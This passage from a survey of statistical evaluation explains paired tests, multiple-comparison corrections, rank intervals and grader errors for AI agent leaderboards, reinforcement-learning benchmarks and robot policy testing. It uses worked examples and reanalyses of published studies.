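| Unpaired test | 11.4 points |
| Paired test | 6.2 points |

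The 7-point gap is significant only in the paired test, and the estimate is not very precise, with an interval from 0.8 to 13.2 points. If the true gap were 7 points, a paired test on 100 tasks would detect it only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 160 tasks.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. With one run per task, the standard errors would be 5.1 points paired and 7.1 unpaired. Five runs cut the paired error by 38% but the unpaired error by only 18%, because most of the unpaired error comes from differences in task difficulty, which repetition doesn't reduce. If the comparison only has to hold for these 100 tasks, the between-task terms drop out and the standard error with five runs is 2.0 points.

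Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Wang compared two models during training. The paired gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved versions of each model.

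A reader who has only the published scores can't calculate a paired test, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what a developer could publish to make it possible. The paired standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two systems' measured scores on each task. In the example it is 0.71 rather than 0.8, because random variation between runs weakens it. Miller recommends a table with the difference, its standard error, its interval and this correlation for each pair of models. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to the correlation. (Miller's own example, with a correlation of 0.5, gives the reduction as a third, but the formula makes it a half.)

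When the correlation is unknown, a rule of thumb from Wang can estimate the paired standard error. Across many benchmarks with one answer per question, this error is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), the ordinary standard error of a single score. For two agents that each solve about 77% of 500 tasks, that is 1.9 points, so a gap below roughly 3.7 points is unlikely to be significant.

### Pass-or-fail tasks and training seeds

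When each system attempts every task once and either passes or fails, *McNemar's test* is the usual paired test. It counts only the tasks that one system passed and the other failed. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either system.

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the test to the top 30 entries on SWE-Bench-Verified. Neighboring entries had a median score gap of one task out of 500 and disagreed on a median of 61 tasks. A pair with those figures would split the disagreements 31 to 30, but a significant result would require a split of at least 39 to 22, a gap of 3.4 percentage points.

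In reinforcement learning, pairing two algorithms' training runs by seed number rarely helps. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm with 100 seeds, then again with the same seeds, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. The evaluator should resample each algorithm's runs separately within each task and calculate the difference in overall scores each time. If the claim extends to new tasks, each resample should use the same draw of tasks for both algorithms.

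### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. (It would be 90% if the tests were independent, but they share systems.)

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. With 45 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0011, so the gap must exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the worked example that is 10.3 points, so the 7-point gap is not significant as one of 45 comparisons, though it would be if it were the only one planned.

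*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a weaker aim, to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported differences below 5%. It multiplies 0.05 by each p-value's rank, counting from the smallest, and divides by the number of tests to get that p-value's limit. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. The table applies all three procedures to the same four p-values.

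| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Differences found | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) recommends an ordinary interval for a pair named in advance and a corrected one for any claim about a winner or a whole tier. A company that has already narrowed its choice to two agents needs no correction. A leaderboard that ranks ten systems compares all 45 pairs, so it needs a correction for all 45. Someone who looks at the ten scores and then tests the highest against the lowest needs the same correction, because chance alone makes those two look different.

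### Rank intervals and tiers

A leaderboard has one row per system, but a paired standard error applies to the difference between two systems. Wang points out that no single error bar per row can be right for every comparison, since the difference between two similar systems may be much less noisy than the difference between either of them and a third.

A *rank interval* gives the range of places a system could hold. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares each model with all the others using paired tests and corrects the p-values with Holm's procedure. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

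Leaderboards can also group systems into tiers. One common method is to go down the list from the top and start a new tier at the first system that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The table shows both methods for five invented agents, assuming a gap must be at least 8 points to be significant after correction.

| Agent | Score | Possible places | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1–3 | 1 |
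| B | 66 | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 64 | 1–4 | 1 |
| D | 57 | 3–5 | 2 |
| E | 50 | 4–5 | 2 |

C and D are in different tiers although their 7-point gap isn't significant. This can happen under any such rule, because A can differ significantly from D even if C doesn't differ significantly from either. Rank intervals avoid this problem because they show that the ranges for C and D overlap. Tiers are easier to read, but a line between two tiers doesn't prove there is a gap between the systems on either side of it.

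Many evaluators get rank intervals more simply, by resampling the data, ranking the systems each time and reporting the range of places. Neuhof and Benjamini found in simulations that this works when all models truly differ but fails when some are tied, because if luck puts one of two equal models ahead, most resamples will put it ahead too. With ties, the resampling intervals covered all of a model's possible places only 66% of the time, against 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's own method. Their method's guarantee applies to each model's interval separately, not to all the intervals at once or to a model picked because it came first.

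*The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026) used the resampling method for a contest in which 102 teams submitted agents to run simulated astronomical surveys. Each agent's score came from three runs on each of four tasks. The 90% intervals for rank spanned at most two places for the top ten teams, but had a median width of 20 places for teams ranked 31 to 60. The typical team's score had a standard error of 149 points, while teams next to each other in the ranking were typically 92 points apart. The paper sensibly recommends reading the middle of the table as groups. Accurate intervals would probably be wider, because a bootstrap of three runs underestimates the spread. The organizers also scored the second-placed team on its three best runs per task, an advantage that its narrow interval doesn't correct for.

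*CoArena* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, reports a range of ranks instead of a single rank. In its sample leaderboard, the first agent is ranked "1 to 2" and the next "1 to 3", and an agent with fewer than 30 comparisons gets no rank.

### Reversed, unresolved or confirmed

Reanalyzing a published ranking can have three results for a pair of systems. The order is *reversed* if better data or a fairer comparison favors the lower-ranked system. It is *unresolved* if the interval for the difference includes zero, so either system could be ahead. It *holds* if, after any correction the claim requires, the interval excludes zero and favors the higher-ranked system. An unresolved order is much more common than a reversed one, and people often mistake it for evidence that the systems are equal.

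To show that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator has to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. By convention this uses a 90% interval, which amounts to one 5% test against each end of the margin. If the two agents in the worked example had the same score, the 90% interval would run from −5.2 to 5.2 points, so a real difference of several points would still be plausible. Even with no measured gap, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 680 tasks with five runs each.

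Huang's analysis labels a pair "underpowered" if its interval includes zero or its gap is under 2 points. These conditions differ because more runs would narrow the interval but would not raise a precisely measured gap of 1 point to 2 points.

### Reinforcement learning with 100 runs

Agarwal and colleagues used their 100 training runs per game on Atari 100k to test how reliable published comparisons of five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) were. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs, and occasionally 10 or 20. The researchers drew smaller sets from the 100 runs to see what scores a paper with so few runs might have reported.

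Published median scores rank OTR above DER. With 100 runs of each algorithm, DER seems better, so the original ranking was probably due to chance in a sample of five runs.

CURL's published lead over DER came from reporting the best of ten evaluations, a bias that extra runs would not have corrected. When Agarwal and colleagues measured both methods at the end of training, the results strongly favored DER. SUNRISE, another method that had reported large gains over DER, used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight identical "settings" and took the best result on each game, which alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead.

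Other published rankings were right but couldn't be established with the usual number of runs. SPR's lead over DER wasn't significant with 5 to 15 runs but was with more. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a researcher who concluded "no improvement" from 15 runs would have been wrong. They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they raised by a known percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the interquartile mean.

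Results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, were less clear. Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on the six tasks that papers usually report. Earlier papers had claimed that eight of them improved on at least one of the others. But the 95% intervals for most of the algorithms overlapped heavily, and most didn't consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat. The researchers conclude that many of the reported improvements are spurious.

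That goes further than overlapping intervals justify. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 2.8 standard errors of the difference, or p = 0.006. Two scores can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. There may also be a real gap when the difference isn't significant, as there was between SPR and DER. Most of these improvements are better described as unresolved, as are the claims that M-IQN beats Rainbow and that C51 beats DQN on the longer Atari benchmark, where the researchers again report heavy overlap.

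"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports the probability of improvement on Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, for pairs in which one algorithm's paper had claimed to beat the other. The probability that UCB-DrAC improved on PLR was only 40% to 50%, so UCB-DrAC was if anything slightly more likely to lose. For several other claimed improvements, the probability was between 50% and 70%.

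A probability of improvement of 60% means that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one 60% of the time on a randomly chosen task, not that the claim has a 60% chance of being true. If the interval around the 60% excludes 50%, the improvement is statistically significant, though modest. If both algorithms' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, 60% corresponds to an average lead of about 0.4 standard deviations and 70% to about 0.7. The Procgen results therefore weaken the claim for UCB-DrAC, while several of the other claimed improvements may be real but smaller than their papers suggested.

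### The top of the agent leaderboards

Dong and colleagues tested the order of the top ten agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified. They grouped agents into tiers by comparing each one with the current tier's leader. Leaders owe their position partly to luck, so the test had to account for selecting the highest score. They repeatedly swapped the agents' labels at random within each task, which makes no systematic difference if the agents are equally good, and recorded the largest test statistic among all the pairs each time. They counted an observed gap as significant only if its test statistic exceeded 95% of these largest values. In simulations with ten equal agents, this method wrongly split the agents into tiers 3% to 6% of the time. Applying Holm's procedure only to the comparisons with tier leaders did so 11% to 24% of the time.

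In all three top tens, no two agents ranked next to each other differed significantly. On SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 possible pairs on each benchmark differed significantly, and each top ten formed a single tier. On OSWorld-Verified, where only seven of the ten agents had per-task results, the top two agents stood apart from the rest.

In September 2024, the top ten systems on SWE-Bench-Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, they spanned 3.6 points, and the largest gap between adjacent systems was 1.4. The test can detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, so it would probably miss a true gap of 2 or 3 points. The number of tiers is also uncertain, since the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of the resamples of the tasks.

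Two other analyses of the leaderboard agree. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighboring pairs in the top 30, even without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Huang gave each of the 12 code repositories equal weight and found that five of the top ten's 45 pairs differed reliably when tested one at a time, but none did when the intervals allowed for all 45 comparisons. All three analyses used the same public results, so they don't independently confirm one another.

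Liu and colleagues also explain why the top agents are hard to tell apart. All of the top ten solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks can distinguish any of them. When the researchers rescored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that separate at least some of the top 20, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But no difference between neighboring agents became significant, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. At the observed rates of disagreement, telling a typical pair of leading agents apart would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

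Each agent on that leaderboard has only one run, and Liu and colleagues warn that their tests leave out run-to-run variation. This warning seems too cautious, because a task on which one agent succeeded by luck shows up as a disagreement between agents and widens the uncertainty. The tests miss only luck that affects many tasks at once, such as a server fault. However, a single run can't show how much of the disagreement would disappear with repeated runs.

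More of a leaderboard's ranking is statistically reliable when its entries span a wider range of ability. The full SWE-bench test set has 2,294 tasks, and its 24 entries score from 0.2% to 52.6%. Liu and colleagues found that 14 of the 23 pairs of neighboring entries differed significantly.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows the same contrast within one leaderboard. It has 89 tasks with at least five attempts at each. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks finds no clear difference between neighbors in 24 of the 25 neighboring pairs among 26 agents, and places 5 to 13 all score between 62% and 67%. But 77% of the 325 possible pairs differ significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Treating all 52,104 runs as independent would make the intervals about half as wide as they should be, and many neighbors would seem to differ.

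No one has shown that the other 23% of pairs are statistically equivalent, which would require their intervals to fit within a chosen margin. With 89 tasks, two agents could differ by several points without a significant result.

So a published ranking can be broadly right but unreliable about which system is first and which is second. This is compatible with the high reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues found for rankings of complete systems.

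### When the grader makes mistakes

A ranking can be wrong because of faulty tests as well as random error in the scores. Dong and colleagues used the results of stricter tests from a project called SWE-ABS to recheck the passing solutions of the top 30 agents on SWE-Bench-Verified. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing solutions, with a median of 17.7%. The true rejection rates had a spread of about 2 percentage points across agents, while neighbors on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

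The correction reversed eight of the 18 neighboring pairs whose scores were not tied. When Dong and colleagues instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed, with a 95% range of four to 11. The reversals are therefore not strong evidence that faulty tests had put agents in the wrong order. The original order of those neighbors was so weakly supported that almost any change of this size would have reordered them. The corrected order isn't reliable either, because no neighboring pair differed significantly after the correction.

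The correction did matter for the larger groups. It cut the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five, and the 18 that dropped out remained nearly tied with one another. A buyer choosing from the original top tier could have picked an agent that the stricter tests place in a lower group, though those tests may also contain mistakes.

Graders can also fail runs that deserve to pass. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld that found this in about one in six failed runs. No benchmark publishes these errors for each agent, so Dong and colleagues had to simulate them.

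Huang found a case in which the choice of grader changes which agent ranks first. AgentRewardBench has 1,302 attempts at web tasks by four agents, with judgments by human experts and by automatic graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when the experts judged the attempts, but GPT-4o came first when the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a language model. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the overall success rate by 7.9 points, and a program that checked the final result underestimated it by 8.6. Before any reweighting, the top two agents were only 1.1 points apart in the experts' judgments, so a slight difference in how GPT-4o-mini graded them was enough to reverse their order.

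Repeating the grading can measure the random part of a grader's error. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran language-model judges ten times on the same answers from ten models. The top model stayed first in every run for all four judges, while some adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. But repetition can't reveal a consistent bias. If a judge always favors one model's style, it will do so in all ten runs, and the ranking will look stable. Detecting this bias requires comparison with human experts or stricter tests.

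### Rankings that held up

Several recent studies repeated their evaluations and got much the same order. Liu and colleagues (not the group that reanalyzed SWE-bench) ranked eight agents on Accelerate Bench separately in each of three rounds of runs. The same agents came first, second and last every time. Between any two rounds, the order changed for only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents, all with similar scores. The three rounds used the same 32 tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the order would hold on new tasks.

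*Business Arena* (2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated business, where small early differences can grow over time. The researchers ran each of 15 models ten times. They randomly split each model's runs into two groups of five, ranked the models using each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. After repeating this 50,000 times, they concluded that the ranking reflects lasting differences between models rather than a few exceptional runs. This is a good check for any evaluator with enough runs. Its main limit is that the two rankings can agree strongly overall even if the order of closely matched models is arbitrary, so the evaluator should also test the pairs that matter.

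*CATArena* (2025), in which coding agents write programs that compete against each other, repeated two tournament rounds four times. It reports that most agents' ranks had a standard deviation of less than one place, while those of agents with a minimal scaffold had standard deviations of up to about two places. Even a shift of one place can change which agent wins.

*DataTrace* (2026) tested seven models twice on each of 64 tasks that involved finding the root cause of problems in data. The tasks came from 13 environments, and the researchers resampled whole environments to get rank intervals. The intervals of the top and bottom models didn't overlap, but those of models ranked next to each other in the middle did. Resampling environments gives stronger evidence than repeating runs alone because it accounts for which environments were chosen, although 13 is a small number to resample.

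Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows how the size of the gap between two models matters. He tested 40 pairs of models on question-answering benchmarks and counted a pair as resolved only if its gap was at least 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the 5% significance level detects with 80% power. This standard is stricter than statistical significance, and 29 of the 40 pairs met it.

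| Gap between the two models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Those benchmarks are mostly larger than agent benchmarks, so the same gaps would be harder to resolve with 100 or 500 tasks. Even with a large gap and a large benchmark, whether the gap can be resolved can depend on what the claim covers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, the fourth-placed model led the fifth by 6.6 points. If the questions are independent, 432 would be enough to resolve that gap. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects, and when Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, the number required rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark has.

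On a single task, establishing a ranking can take many more runs than making a reasonable choice. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that showing the benefit of a larger model would take about 21 runs with each model, and that telling apart agents that used the same model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent. But all the agents improved on the starting program by much more than they differed from one another, so a company that only wanted a better program could have used any of them.

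## Evaluating robot policies in simulation and on hardware

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Most recent policies learn by imitating demonstrations from people. Testing one on a real robot is slow, because someone has to put the objects back after every run and judge what happened. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, write that most studies report success rates from a small number of runs, such as 20 to 40. Some studies don't give the number at all. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found the number of runs behind a success rate in only 70 of them. (The true figure may be a little higher, since the survey counts any number it missed as unstated.)

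### What varies in a robot evaluation

| Source of variation | Example | How to allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Two trainings on the same demonstrations give different policies | Train several times |
| Checkpoint | The version saved after 9,000 training steps beats the one saved after 10,000 | Choose the checkpoint before the test runs |
| Starting positions | The mug stands three centimeters further left | Vary the positions, and use the same ones for every policy |
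| Objects | The gripper holds a tomato but drops a banana | Test many objects, and treat each object as one unit |
| Operators | One person counts a sloppy placement as a success and another doesn't | Hide which policy is running, and have someone else check the scoring |
| Physical drift | The light changes, or a camera gets knocked | Alternate the policies in random order |

Objects and starting positions play the same role as tasks in a software benchmark. Differences between operators and drift in the setup can consistently favor one policy. For example, if a laboratory tests one policy on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the camera is bumped in between, only the second policy is tested with the shifted camera.

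### How little 20 hardware runs can resolve

*SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) presents a wearable frame for recording demonstrations, either by steering a two-armed robot on wheels or by performing the task directly with no robot present. The researchers ran each policy 20 times per task on the real robot. A policy trained on 110 demonstrations recorded by steering the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 runs at putting objects in a box (95% Wilson interval 64.0% to 94.8%) and in 13 of 20 at collecting blocks (43.3% to 81.9%).

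If those two results had come from two policies on the same task, Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.27, which is the probability that chance alone would divide the successes at least that unevenly. With 17 successes for the stronger policy, the difference would be significant only if the weaker one succeeded in 10 runs or fewer. If the true success rates were 85% and 65%, an evaluator would need about 73 runs of each policy for 80% power.

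The table gives the worst case, in which policies succeed about half the time.

| Runs per policy | 95% margin for one policy (points) | Gap detected with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 | 43 |
| 30 | ±17 | 35 |
| 50 | ±13 | 28 |
| 100 | ±10 | 20 |
| 200 | ±7 | 14 |

Twenty runs are enough to detect a very large effect. When Chen and colleagues trained only on demonstrations recorded without the robot, the policy succeeded in 7, 2 and 1 of 20 runs on their three tasks, compared with 17, 13 and 8 for the policy trained by steering. All three differences are significant (p ≤ 0.02).

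Chen and colleagues' main result is harder to establish with so few runs. They conclude that a mixture of 10 demonstrations with the robot and 100 without it, which gave 17, 12 and 8 successes, matches the fully steered data. But when both conditions succeed in 17 of 20 runs, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −23 to +23 percentage points. They acknowledge in their limitations that close counts don't establish equivalence. The mixture is clearly much better than using no robot, but it could still be noticeably worse than the fully steered data.

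A comparison based on few runs can easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order. If one policy has a true success rate of 65% and another 55%, the worse one comes out ahead in about 26% of comparisons with 20 runs each, counting each tie as half a win. With 100 runs each, this falls to about 7%.

### A blind, randomized protocol

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested whether training a policy on many tasks first helps it learn a particular task. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on single tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on those tasks. For each combination of task, policy and test condition, they made 50 hardware runs and, with few exceptions, 200 simulated runs.

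Each bundle of hardware runs used one starting arrangement of objects and included one run of every policy, in random order. The operator didn't know which policy was running. Before each run, the operator saw the live camera picture with the intended arrangement laid over it, and moved the objects until the two matched. The policies therefore faced nearly the same arrangements, and a slow change in lighting affected all of them about equally.

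Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%. Errors of that size matter little for a 20-point gap but could matter for a gap of two or three points.

The researchers tried to make the tasks hard enough that success rates would be near 50%. The margin of error for a single success rate is widest there, but this difficulty avoids comparisons in which both policies nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

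On average across tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the policies trained from scratch, both in simulation and on hardware. The difference was much harder to detect on individual tasks. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on only 3 of 16 simulated tasks that were part of its initial training, even with 200 runs each. With changed lighting, textures and camera positions, it was significantly better on 10 of the 16.

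It was also significantly worse than the policy trained from scratch on one simulated task in each condition. Under normal conditions, it turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs, because in 89 of the 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. Under changed conditions, it did not freeze on that task but did worse at stacking plates. The researchers found no systematic cause for the second result. They didn't correct for testing 16 tasks, so that result could be due to chance.

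The TRI team warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They base this on the size of the effects and the noise in their own experiments, not on a count of papers. The warning is reasonable because they often needed far more runs than usual to detect an effect.

Their intervals apply only to the particular trained policies. The researchers say they left out variation between training runs because measuring it would be very expensive. After the evaluation, they discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the initial training data incorrectly. Repeating the hardware runs would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment. The corrected model performed about the same under normal conditions and better under changed ones.

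### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Hardware runs happen one after another, so an evaluator would like to stop as soon as the better policy is clear. Applying an ordinary significance test after every run would produce too many false positives. A *sequential test* controls the false positive rate however often the evaluator checks the results.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce a sequential test called N-SCORE. It tests whether a new policy has a higher average score than an old one:

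1. Give each run a score from 0 to 1, and start an evidence value X at 1.
2. Run both policies once and subtract the old policy's score from the new one's.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ × (the difference). The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much one result counts. It can depend on earlier results but not on the current one.
4. If X reaches 20, stop and conclude that the new policy is better. Otherwise, run both policies again until the budget is used up.

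The threshold is 1 divided by the accepted error rate, so 20 corresponds to 5%. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average difference is zero or negative, so the average of X stays at or below its starting value of 1. If X reached 20 in more than one evaluation in 20, its average at the stopping point would be above 1, which is impossible. This argument holds whenever the evaluator stops, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose the number of looks in advance.

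Suppose runs count only as success (1) or failure (0), and ξ stays at 0.5. A pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Pairs with the same result leave X unchanged. Eight pairs in favor of the new policy and none against bring X to 25.6, which is enough to stop. With one pair against, stopping requires ten in favor.

Partial credit can provide evidence even when neither policy ever completes the task. If the new policy completes six of a task's eight steps each time and the old one completes two, every pair multiplies X by 1.25. The test stops after 14 pairs, whereas a test based on full success would never reach a decision.

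The paper's proof shows that if the new policy is no better, the test will declare it better at most 5% of the time. The main theorem misstates this guarantee as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better, though the paper states it correctly elsewhere. The share of false results among declared improvements can be higher than 5%.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to TRI's recorded runs on five long simulated tasks and five long hardware tasks. The table shows the total number of runs each method would have used for both policies. STEP is an earlier sequential test for success or failure, and WSR is a general method for bounded scores.

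| Method | Score | Simulated runs | Hardware runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR | Partial credit | 604 | 260 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 70% of the simulated runs and 43% of the hardware runs. On hardware, it found a difference on four of the five tasks, while STEP found a difference on two. WSR did about as well as N-SCORE, so most of the benefit came from partial credit and early stopping, not from the new test.

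These savings are relative to arbitrary batches of 50 and 200 runs per policy, and they depend on large differences between the policies. On one simulated task and one hardware task, N-SCORE used the whole budget without reaching a decision. With partial credit, the test compares average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often. An evaluator who needs to know the success rate should continue after the test has stopped, since a few runs give a wide interval and early stopping tends to inflate the estimated gap between policies.

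The test assumes independent runs under stable conditions. If a gripper wears out halfway through and the wear affects one policy more than the other, no stopping rule will correct for it. Running the policies in bundles, as TRI did, reduces this risk.

### Runs from many laboratories

A single laboratory can control its conditions well, but its results may depend on its own robots, rooms and objects. RoboArena instead uses a distributed network of evaluators, who compare policies in pairs on DROID, a standard robot set-up. This covers a greater variety of scenes and operators than one team could easily arrange.

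Snyder and colleagues write that evaluation platforms such as RoboArena don't provide statistical guarantees for comparisons made from their data. They reanalyzed RoboArena's progress scores for four policies, with up to 641 runs of each policy and a correction for multiple comparisons. The N-SCORE method separated all four policies using 1,419 runs in total, while the WSR method used 1,881 and couldn't separate π0 from PG-Diff. Both methods ranked π0-FAST first.

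The reanalysis treats the runs as independent, but runs from the same laboratory may share an operator, a camera position or a type of task that the laboratory prefers. For a claim about new laboratories, the evaluator should therefore treat each laboratory as one unit. This also prevents a laboratory with many runs from dominating the result.

### Tightening real-world intervals with an imperfect simulator

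A simulator can run a policy thousands of times, but the success rate it measures may be wrong for the real robot. In the TRI study, for example, policies turned a mug the right way up more often on hardware than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while human operators let the robot finish. When the researchers cut off the hardware runs after the same fixed time, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

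Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, builds on a statistical technique called *prediction-powered inference*. The evaluator draws a set of environments, such as combinations of an object and a starting position, and simulates the policy in all of them. The evaluator then picks some of the environments at random and runs the real robot there too. The estimate is

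average simulated score over all environments + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired environments

Suppose the policy averages 0.70 over 760 simulated environments. In the 60 that also had real runs, the real scores average 0.10 lower than the simulated ones. The estimate for the real robot is then 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

With many simulations, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 differences between real and simulated scores. If the simulator usually predicts which environments are hard, these differences vary less than the real scores, and the interval gets narrower. When real and simulated scores have the same spread, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − correlation) times the variance of the real scores, so the simulator narrows the interval only if the correlation is above 0.5.

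The method's guarantee requires three things:

- The environments must be independent draws from the distribution that the claim covers, including those that the evaluator only simulates.
- Each real run must have a simulated counterpart in the same environment.
- Scores must lie within known limits, such as 0 and 1.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. If these conditions hold, a poor simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid.

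Badithela and colleagues tested this with pick-and-place tasks. They tried one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, with other objects. They scored 60 objects both in simulation and on hardware, averaging five hardware runs for each real score. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure of savings, matching that with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more testing.

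They also tested π0, a general robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59, and the method saved a little over 20% of the hardware runs. Without the fourth and hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. Most of the useful correlation therefore seems to have come from real and simulated robots both performing poorly at that position.

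An evaluator can measure the correlation on the first few dozen pairs before building thousands of simulated scenes. But calculating one interval with the simulator and one without, then reporting the narrower, would invalidate the guarantee. Badithela and colleagues offer a version that avoids this problem by dividing the allowed error between the two intervals.

Their experiments only approximate the first condition. The real set had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate library. The researchers removed library objects that had no real counterpart, but the rest could still be easier or harder to grasp than the real set. That would shift the estimate, and the paired runs couldn't correct this because they include only the real objects.

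### LIBERO near its ceiling

Many papers test robot policies only in simulation, often on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. It has four suites of ten tasks, and the usual protocol runs each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists average success rates of 97.5% for both its own small model and the much larger RIPT-VLA, and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. At these success rates, the standard error from 2,000 independent runs is about 0.35 points, so a gap between two systems must reach about one point to be statistically significant, even for a claim limited to the same 40 tasks.

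*LeapBot-JAC* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) reports gains of about that size from changing how a policy divides its predictions between the near and the more distant future. When the researchers added this change to two existing systems, FastWAM's LIBERO score rose from 97.0% to 98.3%, and LeapBot-WA's from 97.3% to 98.3%. With 2,000 evaluation runs per score, the p-values would be about 0.007 and 0.03 if the evaluation were the only source of randomness. But the researchers trained each version only once, and a standard deviation of just one point between training runs would make both gains weak evidence for the method.

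Systems with nearly equal scores on LIBERO can differ greatly under less familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus varies seven features of the original tasks: camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. Without further training, the original FastWAM scored 53.5% on LIBERO-Plus and LeapBot-WA scored 73.1%, although they were only 0.3 points apart on LIBERO.

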